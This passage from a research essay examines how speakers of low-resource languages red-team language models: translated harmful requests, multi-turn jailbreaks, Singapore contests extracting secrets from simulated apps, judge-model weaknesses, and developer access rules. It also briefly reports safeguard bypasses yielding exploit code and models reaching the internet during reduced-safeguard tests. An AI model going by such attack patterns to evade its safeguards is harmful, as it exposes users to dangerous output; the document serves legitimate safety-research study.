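| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski report that human testers raised the average rate from 59.8% to 75.8%, a gain of 16 points. A gain of about 12 points is the safer figure, because the gains average 11.5 points across the four African languages and 12.3 with English included. The 59.8% is the plain average of the rates for the five languages. The same calculation for human testers gives 72.1%, so the researchers must have calculated the 75.8% differently, probably by pooling all the conversations. Pooling gives more weight to languages with more conversations, and Afrikaans, which had the highest rate, also has the most conversations in the paper's breakdown by model. The paper's conclusion gives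 different totals, 59.5% and 77.1%.

Even 12 points overstates how much knowing the language helped, because the two columns cover different models. The rates in the first column match totals out of 385, or 55 conversations with each of seven models. The human testers tried only three models and did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant overall. They also judged their own conversations, while the fixed messages were graded using answers translated back into English.

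English gained 15.3 points although nobody translated anything, so that gain must come from the change of models or grading, or from having a person react to each answer. Only Afrikaans gained more. Marx and Dunaiski found a strong correlation between translation scores and success, and they conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But with only four translated languages, a correlation cannot separate translation quality from other differences between Afrikaans and isiXhosa. Speakers who corrected the wording still succeeded far less often in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, so bad translation was probably not the only reason for the low rates.

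Success rates also varied widely between individual testers, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu and from 37% to 74% in isiXhosa. In both languages, the least successful tester did worse than the fixed machine-translated messages. A company that recruited only one isiZulu speaker could therefore easily conclude that its model was much safer than it is.

### The joint test led by Singapore

Government institutes used speakers mainly to check translations and grade answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise by institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated about 700 English requests into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, which produced over 6,000 translated requests. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime,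 intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B.

Both models were usually a little less safe outside English. Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. The models differed by up to 31 points on some subjects, and Kiswahili had one of the largest gaps between them. These figures come from a single run in each language.

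The exercise also compared the human graders' verdicts with the judge model's. They differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, the two highest rates, and on between 6.7% and 10.6% in Mandarin, Farsi, French and Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they differed on no more than 5%. The judge model was therefore not always more reliable in languages with more digital text.

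The human graders and the judge model disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The judge model tended to accept these answers because of the warning. The same thing happened in English, so the human graders were partly correcting a general weakness of the judge model. Human grading also had problems, since most languages had few graders and some graders changed their minds when they reread an answer.

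Speakers also caught faults in the test itself. The Canadian team found that translation software kept mixing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of its output. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright on a T. S. Eliot poem, but the copyright had already expired in Canada. An automated test would have counted a harmless answer as a failure.

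The speakers could do all of this without querying the models themselves. Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. In a later joint test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran those too. National wealth does not fully explain which countries ran models, because Canada has no recorded runs either. The reports do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run them.

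Knowledge and access can therefore come from different institutions, which weakens the premise if it means that the same person needs both. But a speaker who receives a file of answers can't ask a follow-up question when one looks odd, and asking such questions may explain much of the South African testers' success. The agent test also showed that a judge model's performance on one task may not carry over to another. The judge models' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the model, and this time Kiswahili was among the worst languages, along with Telugu and Hindi.

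### Singapore's two contests

Singapore's first contest gave speakers more freedom than the joint test did. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI tests, brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Participants questioned Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a model made for Southeast Asian languages. The organisers asked them to act like ordinary users and look for cultural stereotypes in the answers, so the contest did not test whether the models refused dangerous requests.

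In workshops before the contest, the in-person testers discussed which prejudices mattered most in their countries, starting from the categories in a well-known American test of bias. IMDA reports that the Indian participants added caste, which a translation of the American test would have missed. Vietnamese participants explained that age prejudice in their country tends to favour the old over the young, so a translated test might have checked for bias in the wrong direction.

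Testers in Singapore flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Online testers flagged 3,104, of which the annotators accepted 1,887. In both rounds, the annotators rejected about 40% of what testers had flagged. Some cases were debatable even for people who knew the culture. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as biased, but the organisers thought it might be sensible advice.

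The contest is better evidence for the value of local knowledge than for a safety gap in low-resource languages. In the Singapore round, 86% of the accepted cases took only one message, but one-message successes earned three points and three-message successes earned one. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases, but IMDA acknowledges that the testers' own language skills affected that share. The languages tested, such as Hindi, Thai and Indonesian, all have much more digital text than Hausa or Zulu.

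The second contest, in January 2026, was more relevant to low-resource languages. It had more than 80 testers from 14 countries, and their languages included Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Every tester attacked the same seven simulated apps in two versions, one in English and one in their own country's language. Each app contained a secret that it was supposed to protect. The apps ran on a newer version of SEA-LION or on Google's Gemma 3.

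IMDA sorted the attacks into four kinds and calculated how often each succeeded. Three kinds worked better in the regional languages than in English. The success rate of one rose from 22% in English to 53%, while that of another rose by only one percentage point. The fourth kind, which relied on social and cultural conventions, succeeded 38% of the time in English and 26% in the regional languages. This is surprising, since local knowledge should have helped most with these attacks. The figures are averages over all the regional languages, so they cannot be used to compare Khmer, Lao or Burmese with Japanese or Chinese.

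Attacks that worked in one language did not necessarily work in another. The Vietnamese team solved the easy tasks in Vietnamese within 30 minutes, then tried a similar approach on apps in other languages, such as Malay, without comparable results. In another case, a Cambodian tester failed to get an app's secret by asking in English but got it by asking in Khmer. The two requests were worded differently, so IMDA could not attribute the difference to language alone. Also testing a faithful translation of each request could have separated the effect of language from the effect of wording.

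### Where researchers and developers look

Speakers can contribute only to the tests that someone decides to run, and those decisions still favour English. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), the 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, which covered nearly 300 publications, found that the gap between English and other languages was widening and that safety papers often poorly document the languages they study.

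The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues searched specifically for work on low-resource languages and kept 50 studies from about 1,500 records. Most of that drop is weak evidence of how scarce the research is, because the search terms were broad and the results included duplicates and irrelevant papers. More usefully, the review names eight safety benchmarks for particular parts of Asia but only three for African languages: LSR, UbuntuGuard and Uhura.

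That count is out of date because it leaves out AfriGuard and TukaBench, which both appeared in 2026. The review covers only studies written in English from major academic databases, so it may also have missed work that researchers published locally. Even a complete count wouldn't measure how good the benchmarks are in each language.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the quality of 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They assessed each language separately instead of relying on a dataset's overall description. Some material that its creators presented as the work of native speakers was machine-translated English, and several apparently separate datasets reused the same text with new labels. One project had translated and checked its Hausa and Swahili data in the same way, but only the Hausa version fell below the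 project's own quality threshold.

The most serious gap was that neither Hausa nor Swahili had any natively written material on self-harm or sexual content. A developer who wants to know how a model responds to a suicidal Hausa speaker can currently use only translations from this pool of data, and these may differ considerably from how people express such distress in Hausa.

Onuoha and colleagues argue that developers fixed the weakness that was easy to measure, single translated requests, but not the one in long conversations, because they lacked good data in African languages. The South African results do not support this explanation well, since long conversations produced harmful answers even more often in English, which has more safety data than any other language. Long conversations seem to be a general weakness of those models, so better Hausa or Zulu data alone would probably not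 remove it.

Developers disclose little about their own multilingual red teaming, as the technical reports discussed earlier show, but some have supported outside work. OpenAI employees helped write the Uhura paper, and IMDA thanks Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, for taking part in its first contest.

Cohere has also released red-teaming data through its multilingual Aya project, so outsiders can reuse the requests on other companies' models. Onuoha and colleagues list this dataset among the few that developers widely cite as evidence of multilingual safety, and in their audit they use it as an example of good coverage in French. Masakhane's projects are closer to the languages at issue, because African researchers chose the tasks and people translated them. But Uhura's questions came from English benchmarks, so human translation improved the wording but did not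 add questions about local dangers.

### What machine translation can find alone

A safety test that involves no speakers of the language now takes little time or hardware. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports one that ran on a single consumer computer in about two hours. A downloadable model translated 100 harmful requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, Llama 3.1 8B answered them, and a small safeguard classifier graded the answers. The reported results leave out 25 requests about copyright, which turned out to measure the model's ability instead of its safety.

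Llama gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%, with the highest rates in Swahili and Bengali. If the true English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers to 75 requests would be less than one in a thousand. A developer could repeat a test like this for every new model, in every language the translation software supports.

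The size of the gap is much less certain. The grader belongs to the Llama Guard family, which tended to miss harmful requests in African languages when Azime and colleagues tested it. The grader may also have flagged some garbled answers as unsafe. The same Llama model understood little Yoruba in Anyanwu and colleagues' test, so some answers may seem safe because the model didn't understand the request. A speaker of the language could resolve much of this uncertainty in an afternoon by reading the 35 flagged answers and a sample of the others, which wouldn't require an account with any AI company.

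Machine translation also can't add local dangers that are missing from the English list, such as caste prejudice or the toxic products in the Hausa study. Outsiders can sometimes find these dangers by reading. Adan and colleagues describe how a team from Georgia Tech and Google Research tested medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries. The team drew on medical papers and World Health Organization guidelines, and no author had an African affiliation.

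That approach works only for dangers that someone has already documented where outsiders can find them. A national health guideline may cover a common herbal remedy, but it is less likely to mention a poisonous product that traders in one city sell under a local name. The people who know about such products may be pharmacists or market traders with no background in AI, so someone else would have to turn their knowledge into a test.

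The second premise is therefore false for direct requests about dangers that are the same everywhere, if translation software handles the language reasonably well. A team with no speakers of the language can find those failures, as Yong and colleagues did in 2023. The premise is much stronger for local dangers and for languages that the software doesn't support. Speakers are also useful for checking the results of automated tests, though they can do that without their own access to the model. They most clearly need to query the model themselves when a failure appears only after several messages, because each question depends on the previous answer.

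## What outside testers can reach and what they may do

A Zulu speaker who wants to question a commercial model over several messages must do so on its developer's terms. These terms limit how much the speaker can learn about a failure and may allow the developer to close the speaker's account for trying to find one.

### Structured access

In structured access, a developer lets outsiders use a model under set controls without handing over its parameters. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides these controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what purpose and with which features. Some are part of the software, such as refusal training, and others are part of the procedure for granting access. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.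 Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. The simplest is to keep the parameters on the developer's own servers.

Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a system gives less protection than letting people use a model that the developer runs. Microsoft researchers tried partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They released the model without the code that makes it produce text, but anyone who found replacement code online could use it in full. A developer also can't take back information once it is public. A company that runs the model itself can make users log in, monitor their requests, block people who break the rules and withdraw features that turn out to be dangerous.

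These controls apply to safety testers as well as criminals, but they don't have to stop researchers from studying a model's internals. Shevlane suggests that developers could let academics run tests on the internals of a private model without giving them the model itself. Such a service would have let Aziz and colleagues check whether a commercial model detects harm in Amharic prompts that it doesn't refuse.

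### What each level of access reveals

The table runs from the most open level of access to the most restricted.

| Access | Language failures a tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat website | Dangerous answers to single questions, failures in long conversations | Reliable rates, and failures that the website's extra instructions prevent |
| Paid API | Rates of unsafe answers and over-refusal in each language | Whether the model or a classifier failed |
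| Subsidised API | The same, in more languages and with more attempts | The same |
| Fine-tuning | Whether more safety examples in a language would help | What the original training data contained |
| Reduced safeguards | Failures in the model that a classifier normally covers up | How often ordinary users meet them |
| Unreleased models | Failures that the developer can still fix before release | Failures that appear only in everyday use |
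| Work inside the company | Unpublished test results and the amount of training data in each language | Local dangers that nobody on the team knows about |

A pharmacist in northern Nigeria could use free chat to discover that a model calls a poisonous local product safe, but free chat is far too slow for measuring how often such failures occur. Zhang and colleagues collected 31,500 answers from each model configuration they tested. A person typing one request a minute for eight hours a day would need about 66 days to collect that many from one configuration.

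An API removes that obstacle but costs money to use. Companies charge by the token, and models split words in some low-resource languages, such as Amharic, into many fragments, so a request can cost more than the same request in English. Zhang and colleagues also found inconsistent answers in low-resource languages, which means testers must pay for more attempts per request. A budget large enough for a good test in English may therefore be too small for one in Amharic. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) call the cost of such research an inequitable barrier. Free credits reduce that cost but don't let testers see more than a paying customer can.

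Even a tester with plenty of money may not know exactly what they have tested. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not clearly explain when they had changed a model or which filters they had added. If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Hausa in June than in March, the tester can't tell whether the developer retrained the model or adjusted a filter.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on the user's own examples. In 2024, many developers offered it through their APIs. A tester could use it to repeat part of Shen and colleagues' experiment on a commercial model, by training the model on Hausa safety examples and measuring whether its refusals improve. A large improvement from a few hundred examples would suggest that the model could already process Hausa well enough, but that its earlier training had included too few refusals in Hausa. No improvement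 would be harder to interpret, because the examples might be poor or the model might process Hausa too poorly to learn from them. The developer may reject training data that contains harmful requests.

Developers can reduce safeguards for testers in two ways. They can switch off only the classifier, which lets a tester grade the model separately, as described earlier, and measure its language safety gap. Or they can provide a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. This model refuses nothing in any language, so it has no safety gap to measure, but it is a good check on comprehension. If it gives useless answers in Zulu, the ordinary version's low attack success rate in Zulu is probably due to poor Zulu.

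Companies have given this kind of access mainly to testers of weapons and hacking risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that cybersecurity and biosafety organisations tested models with and without safeguards, and that a panel of experts tried biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. In 2026, OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute run hacking tests with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Irregular, a security company, also tested models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models reached the public internet during both Irregular's and the institute's tests, although the institute had deliberately allowed this. Such incidents give developers a reason to limit the number of testers with this access.

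### How developers chose their testers

In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers (OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection) by interviewing researchers and studying the companies' documents. They concluded that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Four of the six offered researchers subsidised API access, but how they selected applicants was somewhat unclear. The findings show how much freedom the companies had, but not that any of them rejected a language project for commercial reasons.

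Some developers also donated to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government scheme that supports researchers based in the United States. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic gave credits too, but not for research on model safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had outsiders test models before release. Anthropic and Inflection picked experts in fields that matched their own priorities, particularly biosecurity, but Anthropic also used experts in multilingual and multicultural red teaming throughout a model's life. A company that follows its own priorities may therefore still consider languages, though it alone decides whether they are a priority.

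By November 2025, OpenAI had described its approach in more detail, listing the main risks for independent evaluation as biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. For GPT-5, outside teams tested long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI mentioned separate work with doctors and mental health experts, which could matter for some of the innocent questions discussed earlier, but it did not include languages in its list of main risks.

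### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers went further and arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, which lets them watch a model develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Accenture, a consulting company, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

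According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators publish.

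Anthropic used that right on the team's first report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

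OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table below gives the subject of each assessment at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, beginning with AI's effect on the speed of AI research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Red teaming, safeguards, and whether models behave as intended |
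| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training |

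None of these subjects is language safety. Accenture's subject is broad enough to include it, and Anthropic expects the company to contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which could extend to businesses with Swahili-speaking customers. Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests, so it could point out that a test for manipulation exists only in English. But neither evaluator has promised to look at languages.

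The OpenAI assessments are also small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

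Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

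Leaving languages out of these programs probably does less harm than it seems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. For example, a model might do damage inside the company long before release, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. These are good reasons to study loss of control from inside the company. But a model that calls a toxic product safe in Hausa does its damage after release, when anyone with an account can test for the failure by asking the same question.

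Inside access matters more for explaining such failures and for checking a company's claims. An embedded evaluator could find out how many Hausa examples the safety training included, or whether the classifier ever flags anything in Hausa. At Anthropic, an evaluator could ask for the per-language results behind the company's published pooled score. Those questions would take far less time than the assessments now under way and would not require the evaluator to speak any of the languages.

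### Why most testers cannot reach unreleased models

Harrington and Vermeulen report that developers demand strict confidentiality from people who test unreleased models because they fear leaks about what the models can do. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercial details, such as how much computing power it uses. Shevlane's point about publishing information also applies here, because closing a tester's account doesn't erase what the tester saw the model do.

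Developers therefore rely on contracts, which limit what their chosen testers may report. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements. Testers must submit any publication for written approval, and everything an unreleased model writes is confidential. The definition includes individual versions and snapshots of a model. Suppose a Hausa speaker found a dangerous answer in an early snapshot that was never released. The answer could remain confidential even after OpenAI released the finished model, so the speaker would have to get approval or find the failure again in the public version. One of the extracts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would be out of date. Transluce's agreement similarly bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

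For low-resource languages, the main drawback of testing only after release is delay. A developer that learns of a failure before release can fix it before any speaker encounters it. Outside testers without early access can't start until release day, and a careful test needs translators, native-speaking graders and often a grant. Early access for a few speakers of these languages could reveal the same kinds of failure as later testing, but before they affect anyone.

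### When a test looks like misuse

Developers forbid customers to produce harmful content, but safety testers try to produce it to show that they can. All six developers in Harrington and Vermeulen's study had such rules. A researcher who sends a model 315 harmful requests in Swahili looks much like a criminal doing the same, so the company may suspend either one.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public interest research. Such suspensions are apparently uncommon. Harrington and Vermeulen, who cite that finding, describe one case in which Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without a refund, while researchers were using them to test whether its image generator copied protected work.

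Testing in a low-resource language could lower or raise a researcher's risk of suspension. A company whose monitoring software misses harmful requests in Hausa will also miss a researcher who sends them. But several of the classifiers that Azime and colleagues tested often flagged harmless requests in African languages. Such software could flag a researcher who was only measuring over-refusal, and the employee who handled the complaint might not be able to read the requests. These are inferences from the classifiers' error rates, as none of the reported suspensions concerned language research.

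Companies can exempt testers when they want to. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied versions of their models that did not ban people for forbidden requests. The organisers limited the risk with secure laptops and rules for reporting findings. More recent exemptions depend on the subject. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let vetted organisations do security work that the normal safeguards would block. A researcher who studies whether using Yoruba weakens those safeguards might qualify, but one who studies self-harm or poisonous products in Yoruba would have no reason to apply.

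Some companies let suspended researchers appeal. In 2024, OpenAI had an appeals process, but Harrington and Vermeulen judged that few developers had an adequate one, and they recommended a fast track for researchers. Anthropic also accepts appeals through an online form. Even a successful appeal may come too late for a study comparing several models, because the other models may have changed by the time the account is restored.

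### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. In the legal part, a company commits not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing what they find. In the technical part, it protects their accounts from suspension, either by having a trusted outside body approve researchers in advance or by offering a transparent appeals process.

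The legal part responds to laws against hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by exceeding authorised access, and it lets companies sue for losses. Longpre and colleagues argue that the wording is broad enough to deter people who test AI models. Prosecution is less likely now that the US Department of Justice has said it will not use the law against security research done solely in good faith, but companies can still sue. The EU's equivalent directive encourages member states to let people report security gaps but does not require states to protect researchers.

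Harrington and Vermeulen found that AI companies' promises not to pursue outside researchers were too narrow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere all paid rewards for reports of security flaws in 2024, but only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised not to pursue good-faith security researchers. A security flaw might let an attacker read another customer's conversations, while an unsafe answer in Hausa is a safety flaw. It was unclear whether any of the promises covered research on safety flaws.

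*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programs that accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. All three would help with failures in low-resource languages. A standard form could ask for the original request, a translation and the reason the answer is dangerous locally. Without those details, an employee in San Francisco might see nothing wrong with the answer. A shared system would matter most for open-weight models. Anyone can run a copy of GPT-OSS-20B, so a report sent only to OpenAI about the model's Hausa answers would not reach the other companies that have built products on it.

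### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to those models, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They must also consider the security risks of giving this access. The commitment covers a company's own evaluation teams and the outside experts it appoints, but not university researchers whom no company has appointed.

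A separate commitment applies after a model's release and can cover independent academics. Companies agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable public model and to the version of that model with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for judging applications. They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting users' data and the company's disclosure procedure. The commitment gives the evaluators it covers much of what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

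But academics have no right to be among those evaluators. Each company writes its own criteria, decides how many evaluators are adequate, and can leave out models that qualify as similarly safe to one it has already assessed. The access is also for monitoring systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A researcher would have a good case for free access to test whether questions about nerve agents in Hausa get past a model's safeguards, but a much weaker case to test questions about a poisonous product from a local market, even though far fewer people have tested for that danger.

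## Who qualifies: the eligibility criteria one by one

The third premise is that eligibility criteria keep speakers of low-resource languages out of access programs or steer them to other subjects. Some rules formally exclude people, for example by country. Others discourage eligible people, for example by requiring a bank card that few people in their country own. Formal exclusions are easy to find because companies publish them, but discouragement is harder to measure because nobody counts the researchers who read the terms and never apply.

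OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of API credits to researchers who study AI's risks, its effects on society or how to deploy it responsibly. The credits last for 12 months and work with any of the company's public models.

### Country

Applicants must be "based in countries supported by our API", according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. In June 2026, OpenAI's list of those countries included all 54 African members of the United Nations, all eight countries of South Asia, all 11 of South-East Asia, and Papua New Guinea, whose people speak more than 800 languages. The country rule therefore does not exclude anyone in the countries where most speakers of Zulu, Hausa or Javanese live.

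The list omits China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. China, Russia and Iran are each home to most speakers of several low-resource languages, including Uyghur, Tibetan and Zhuang in China, Bashkir and Chechen in Russia, and Gilaki and Mazanderani in Iran. Omitting Cuba does not exclude most Spanish speakers, because they live elsewhere.

Google's June 2026 list of supported countries for its Gemini API also covered all of Africa, and it included Venezuela but left out Myanmar and Afghanistan. Google advises people in unlisted places to try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so they may still be able to use it. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* had a shorter list in April 2026. It left out 13 countries that OpenAI supported, nine of them in Africa.

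| Country | Low-resource languages with their main community there | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Amharic, Oromo | Yes | Yes | Since spring 2026 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | Lingala, Tshiluba | Yes | Yes | Since September 2026 |
| Somalia | Somali | Yes | Yes | Not in April 2026 |
| Mali | Bambara | Yes | Yes | Not in April 2026 |
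| Myanmar | Burmese, Shan | Yes | No | No |
| China | Uyghur, Tibetan, Zhuang | No | No | No |
| Russia | Bashkir, Chechen | No | No | No |
| Iran | Gilaki, Mazanderani | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | Warao, Pemon | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's omissions matter more than a gap in a credit scheme would, because people in an unsupported country can't buy access either. Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported that Claude opened to Ethiopian users on 1 May. Until then, researchers in Ethiopia could not officially test any Claude model in Amharic or Oromo, two of the ten languages in the AfriGuard tests. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by a Russian state news agency, names Myanmar, Afghanistan and Yemen among the countries still missing in November. It does not mention Somalia or Mali, so their current status is less certain.

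Companies rarely explain these choices. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how Claude and its API became available in the DRC in late September. The country's digital ministry had approached Anthropic, and a Congolese organisation had campaigned publicly for access, but neither the ministry nor Anthropic disclosed what had changed. Mbaya objects more to the missing criteria than to the exclusion. Sanctions, payment systems, tax registration or data-protection law could each explain why a country is missing from the list, but a government that wants its country added has no published conditions to meet.

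Before September, people in the DRC reached Claude through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Some also needed a card issued abroad or a friend to pay for them. Mbaya points out that these users were breaking Anthropic's terms from the first day and could lose their accounts. That is a poor basis for research, because a team could lose one of its models halfway through a comparison and could hardly report the failures it found without admitting how it got access.

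A speaker who lives abroad usually has an easier route, because OpenAI's rule is about where applicants are based. A Tibetan speaker in India or Nepal can apply, and so can a Uyghur speaker in Kazakhstan. All three companies support those countries. Researchers anywhere can also test open-weight models, as Ivanova did when she studied Bashkir in Qwen2.5. The country rules still exclude people with local knowledge inside China, Russia and Iran, but they don't make any of these languages impossible to test.

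Anthropic considers ownership as well as location. In September, Mbaya described a clause that lets the company refuse businesses with majority owners in unsupported countries. The updated policy, in effect since 12 November 2026, keeps ownership as a condition and excludes overseas businesses controlled from unsupported areas, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Sputnik reports that the bar covers all staff of an organisation registered or headquartered in such an area, wherever they work, so a research group in Yangon could not gain access by sending a colleague to Bangkok.

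Some programs set a much narrower geographical limit. Anthropic's fellowship gives outside researchers funding and a mentor for full-time work on AI safety, and its original announcement welcomed people regardless of previous experience. But applicants for the 2026 cohorts needed permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, according to Signpost News. A Zulu speaker in Durban can buy Claude access and still not qualify for the fellowship. This limit probably excludes more speakers of low-resource languages than any of the API lists, though the fellowship is small, with 10 to 15 places planned in the original announcement.

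### Nationality

A residence rule lets a Nigerian student living in Boston take part. For almost three weeks in June 2026, a US government order made eligibility depend on nationality instead.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

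Language played no part in the decision. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same.

If Anthropic had blocked only the people the order covered, the Nigerian student would have lost access while an American classmate who spoke only English kept it. Most native speakers of Zulu, Hausa and Javanese are not US citizens, so almost none of them could have tested the model, even at American universities. Instead, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

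Access returned first to institutions that the government had approved. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and all were US organisations. A university laboratory that studies African languages would have fitted neither category. Fable 5 remained unavailable. In the same week, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

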